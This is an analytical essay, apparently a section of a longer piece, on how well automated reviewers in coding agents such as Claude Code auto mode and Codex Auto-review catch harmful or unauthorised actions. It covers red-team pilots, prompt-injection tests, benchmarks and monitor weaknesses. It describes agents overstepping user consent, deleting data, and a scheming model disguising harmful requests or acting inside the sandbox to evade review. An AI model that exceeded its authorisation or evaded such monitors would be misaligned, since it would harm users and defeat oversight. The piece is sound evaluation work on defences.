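Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The stronger reviewer caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

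That 7% combines the unseen attacks with the ones Anthropic used to make improvements, so the rate on unseen attacks alone is probably a little higher. Anthropic also warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. Neither company says who paid for the pilot. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no numbers, but lists problems that remain difficult for such reviewers, including deciding what counts as a user authorising an action. Apollo sells a monitoring product for agents.

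The second comparison concerned prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios, ten times each, against Claude Code and Codex.

| Agent | With automated reviewer | With full access and no reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% on average |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The right-hand column suggests that the zero is mostly due to the models, although Anthropic presents it as a strength of auto mode. If the 0.09% averages the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Codex's result is better evidence that automated review helps. Auto-review, together with its sandbox, reduced successful attacks from about 137 to 42 of 720, or by 69%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published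 the comparison.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, even if all the attempts were independent. Ten runs of one scenario are much alike, though, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would optimise them against the current one. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack that the researcher Rehberger reported less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result. It succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of every five runs, though he cautioned that the samples were small.

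### Flagged sessions

The third comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant something like an overwritten scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity Anthropic tested.

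These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged all the harmful sessions, plus 937 harmless ones in manual mode and 2,562 in auto mode, the figures would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally dangerous.

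Something like this could happen because auto mode sessions tend to be longer, which gives the safety systems more to react to. A blocked attempt at something dangerous might also trigger a flag, though in that case the reviewer would be partly responsible for the lower figure. Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. The number of sessions in each group would help settle this, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

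Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had less delicate tasks. Manual-mode sessions can include commands that an allow rule let through, so some of the harm in the 6.3% may have come from commands nobody approved. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode isn't a disaster in real use, but it doesn't establish that auto mode more than halves serious harm.

### Tests by outsiders

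Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench to test the reviewer's known weakness. The benchmark has 128 requests for work on software systems, where the user's aim is clear but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk is not. In attempting them, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

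Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. But even among the 160 actions it examined, the reviewer blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, which is no better than blocking at random.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they made the requests ambiguous on purpose. Both results point to the same fault, since Anthropic had found that its reviewer's mistakes are mostly about what the user agreed to. The test dates from April, when the reviewer ran on an older model. Anthropic has since added many rules, and nobody seems to have repeated the test. How much the result matters for individual users depends on how often their requests are ambiguous, and ones like "clean this up" are probably common.

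*Shall We Approve?* tested the other weakness, commands whose effects are hidden. The researchers ran auto mode inside Claude Code but used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so they tested Anthropic's design and not the product as sold. Of 682 tasks in which carelessly carrying out a reasonable request would do harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. The runs without approval used a different harness, which may account for some of the gap. The choice of agent made a far larger difference, with 52.7% of tasks ending in harm when DeepSeek-V3.2 ran without approval.

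A further test used 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 64 of them under auto mode and in 73 when the agent ran without approval, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a temporary copy of the workspace with the network off. It records which files changed and which addresses the command tried to reach, then gives that record to a reviewer. When they replaced Claude Code's own reviewer with Caper, the share of the 102 tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

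Making the reviewer stricter didn't work nearly as well. Each harmful task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that read the whole conversation but had no record of the command's effects blocked 61.8% of the twins, compared with 1.0% when it had the record. The reviewer has the same difficulty as a user looking at `npm test`, and like Hossain's volunteers, it does better with more information.

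The researchers designed both Caper and the 102 tasks, and neither test included an attacker who knew Caper was there. Caper can't take back a message once it has left the computer, so it keeps the network off. Many ordinary tasks need the network, and for those Caper would have to allow connections to some addresses.

Independent tests are scarce partly because Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code. *Ajar* (2026), another evaluation of agents' defences, could test auto mode only within Claude Code, on whatever actions the agent requested. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's code and policy, but *Shall We Approve?* left Auto-review out because most of the harms in its tests would have happened inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

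### Can one model check another?

Anthropic designed auto mode, ran or commissioned most of the favourable tests, and profits when agents run for longer. It has also published unfavourable results. It called the 17% "the honest number" and wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation about prompt injection. So far, tests without Anthropic's involvement have produced worse results than its own, though their designers sought out hard cases.

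A second objection is that the reviewer and the agent may make the same mistakes, since both are usually Claude models. If the agent takes "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared work, a closely related model may well read it the same way. Withholding the agent's explanations prevents it from arguing its case, but doesn't change how the reviewer interprets the user's request. Using another company's model might help, but it wouldn't solve every problem. *Shall We Approve?* paired a Chinese agent with an OpenAI reviewer, which still missed most of the hidden harm because it lacked information. Nobody seems to have tested whether a reviewer from a different company is better at judging consent.

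A request that misleads the reviewer on one computer will probably mislead it on others, whereas tired users make different mistakes on different days. Kiro's reviewer uses an Anthropic model too, so competing products may share some of the same weaknesses.

The problem is worse if a model has aims of its own. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review shouldn't count as protection against a scheming model, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic's reply for auto mode is limited but fair. The reviewer judges only actions, so it can stop a harmful one even if the agent conceals its reasons, provided the action itself looks harmful.

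### What users give up

People may also watch the agent less once they know something else is checking it. Auto mode encourages this by steering the agent away from asking clarifying questions. When a request is vague, a clarifying question might prevent the overreach that the reviewer is bad at catching.

Whether users end up safer depends on how much more they let the agent do. By the earlier estimate, people answering prompts let through about 90% of harmful actions. If the reviewer misses 17%, the agent would have to attempt more than five times as many harmful actions before the user was worse off (0.90 ÷ 0.17 = 5.3). If the reviewer misses 81%, an increase of about 11% is enough. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If harmful attempts rose by the same amount, these users would be far safer at a 17% miss rate and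 slightly less safe at 81%. The true rate for a given user probably lies between the two, and clear instructions should lower it.

A careful user has more to lose from handing approval to a model. Yan's participants stopped about 60% of the overreach when they approved every action, and Hossain's stopped 76% of harmful requests with the most informative prompt. A model reviewer that catches 83% would do better than both groups, and one that catches 19% would do much worse. The comparison is only rough because the studies involved very different actions. Careful users can go back to manual mode, but Anthropic's change of default also switched people who had been reading their prompts and had never thought to pin a setting.

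A user can share approvals with a second model. In auto mode, Claude Code still prompts for anything an ask rule covers, so the user can let the reviewing model handle routine commands and keep the decision on publishing code or touching a database. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and states in its documentation that auto mode does not replace review of sensitive operations. For an individual, sensitive operations might involve the database behind a small online shop or the only copy of a family archive. Ask rules for the few commands that can damage those things would bring back only a few prompts, which the user might actually read.
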